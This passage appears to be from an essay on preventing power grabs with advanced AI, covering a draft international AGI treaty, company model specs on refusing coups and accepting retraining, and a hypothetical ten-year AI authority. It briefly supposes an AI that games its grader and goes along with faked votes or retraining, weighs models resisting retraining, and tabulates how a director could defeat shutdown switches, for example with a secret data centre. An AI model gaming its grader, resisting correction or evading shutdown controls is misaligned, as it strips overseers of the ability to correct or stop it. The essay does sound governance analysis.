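Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's draft of a similar treaty for AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would need the project's permission to train very large AI models of their own. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. China could join, but not as a founder. Its talks with the United States about AI have not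 yet produced anything comparable.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent. Countries that obey the rules would get 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including treaty amendments, would need two-thirds, which the others could not reach without the United States. It could therefore block any reduction in its own power.

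The draft may even give the United States more than a veto. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, just enough to amend the treaty alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the treaty text omits that condition.

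MacAskill proposes technical and physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over once the project has built AGI.

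Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a powerful country will accept temporary terms, but weaker evidence that it will give up AGI when those terms end. A satellite network was useful to the United States mainly if other countries used it, but a country that controlled AGI might need its partners much less after five years than at the start. If the temporary terms continued until everyone agreed on new ones, the country that liked them best could also keep them in place by stalling.

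AI might help enforce the deadline. MacAskill has described AI systems that could enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely, and the same systems could shut themselves down at the deadline unless the members voted to continue. A government could not then ignore the deadline by finding officials willing to keep working. But it might fake the vote or retrain the system, and an AI that acted only to get a high score from its grader might go along with either.

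### The developers' rules for their models

For now, companies write the rules that their AI systems follow. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their products within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In the new version, OpenAI also tells models to cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*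 (2026) reports.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for a company with so many users to be modest, but OpenAI still draws the boundaries.

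Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives them more responsibility for resisting a seizure of power. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic makes the request. The reasoning is that Claude might replace soldiers and officials, some of whom would have refused, so it should refuse too. Claude is supposed to consider whether the person gaining power uses a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. OpenAI's Model Spec has relied more on limits on use. Its 2025 version ruled out mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice.

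The two companies are more alike in how they revise values. Each has rewritten its document and expects to do so again, so neither code is closed, but the company decides on the revisions. Anthropic invites Claude to disagree but does not want it to resist retraining. A model's refusal to help with a coup could therefore last only until somebody who controlled the company trained a more obedient version. If models did resist retraining, nobody could correct a mistake in their values, so protection against a coup has to come from outside the model, through other companies, courts and governments.

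Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach models what to do in difficult cases. Difficult cases matter for coups because a competent plotter would try to make each request look like routine government business.

### A ten-year authority over dangerous AI

Suppose sixty countries set up an authority for ten years to stop anyone from building AI that could help kill millions of people. Its powers cover only the few dangers that Bostrom's argument for global authority is about. Each country has one vote. The authority can inspect data centres and shut them down, and it has its own powerful AI to help it do so. By the ninth year its director, with the support of several large countries, wants to stay.

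The most valuable clause would specify what happens if the members cannot agree. If the authority continues unless 40 of the 60 members vote to end it, the director needs only 21 loyal members to keep it in place. If it ends unless 40 vote to renew it, the director needs 40. The table shows how this and other clauses could help a later majority, and how the director might defeat each one.

| Clause | How it helps a majority end the authority | How the director could defeat it |
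|---|---|---|
| The authority lapses after ten years unless 40 members vote to renew it | The majority can simply withhold its votes | Announce an emergency just before the vote |
| Any 31 members can end it early | The majority need not wait for the tenth year | Bribe or threaten a few members, or admit new ones that are loyal |
| Any ten members can call a vote, and an outside body counts it | The director can't keep the matter off the agenda | Take control of the communications that the count relies on |
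| Several countries hold shutdown switches for the authority's computers | Members can enforce the result | Build a secret data centre that has no switches |
| The authority has no armed forces | It can't resist members' soldiers | Acquire armed drones and call them inspection equipment |
| Members may leave on a year's notice and keep their access to chips and medicines | Threats against critical members carry less weight | Declare that members who leave are a danger to everyone |
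| Inspectors may use what they see only to prevent attacks | Opponents can organise without fear of blackmail | Classify the opposition as a group planning an attack |
| Nobody may amend these clauses | A frightened majority can't sign them away | Appoint judges who will reinterpret them |

Using an emergency is probably the director's best method, because it weakens most of these clauses at once. Frightened members may vote for renewal, let armed inspectors in and accept a broad definition of an attack. The treaty could reduce this danger by allowing only one six-month extension in an emergency, under a new director. The existing director would then have no personal reason to exaggerate the threat, though the large countries behind the director might still have one.

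The switches matter most if the director ignores a lost vote. They may also be the easiest safeguard to defeat quietly, since the authority's AI could improve enormously in ten years and its engineers would know where the switches were. Members could test them by shutting the authority down for a day every year, on a date chosen by lot. If the director refused the test in the third year, that would reveal the plan while the other countries could still act. The test would not detect a secret data centre, so members would also have to track where the chips went.

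The director's argument for staying might also be true. If the authority had been preventing mass murder, ending it without a replacement would be reckless, and members who knew this might keep renewing an authority they had come to fear. The treaty could require a second organisation, with its own staff and AI, to be ready a year before the deadline, so that members could vote to replace the director and keep the protection. The second organisation would have to come from different countries and use different AI, or the director might already control it.
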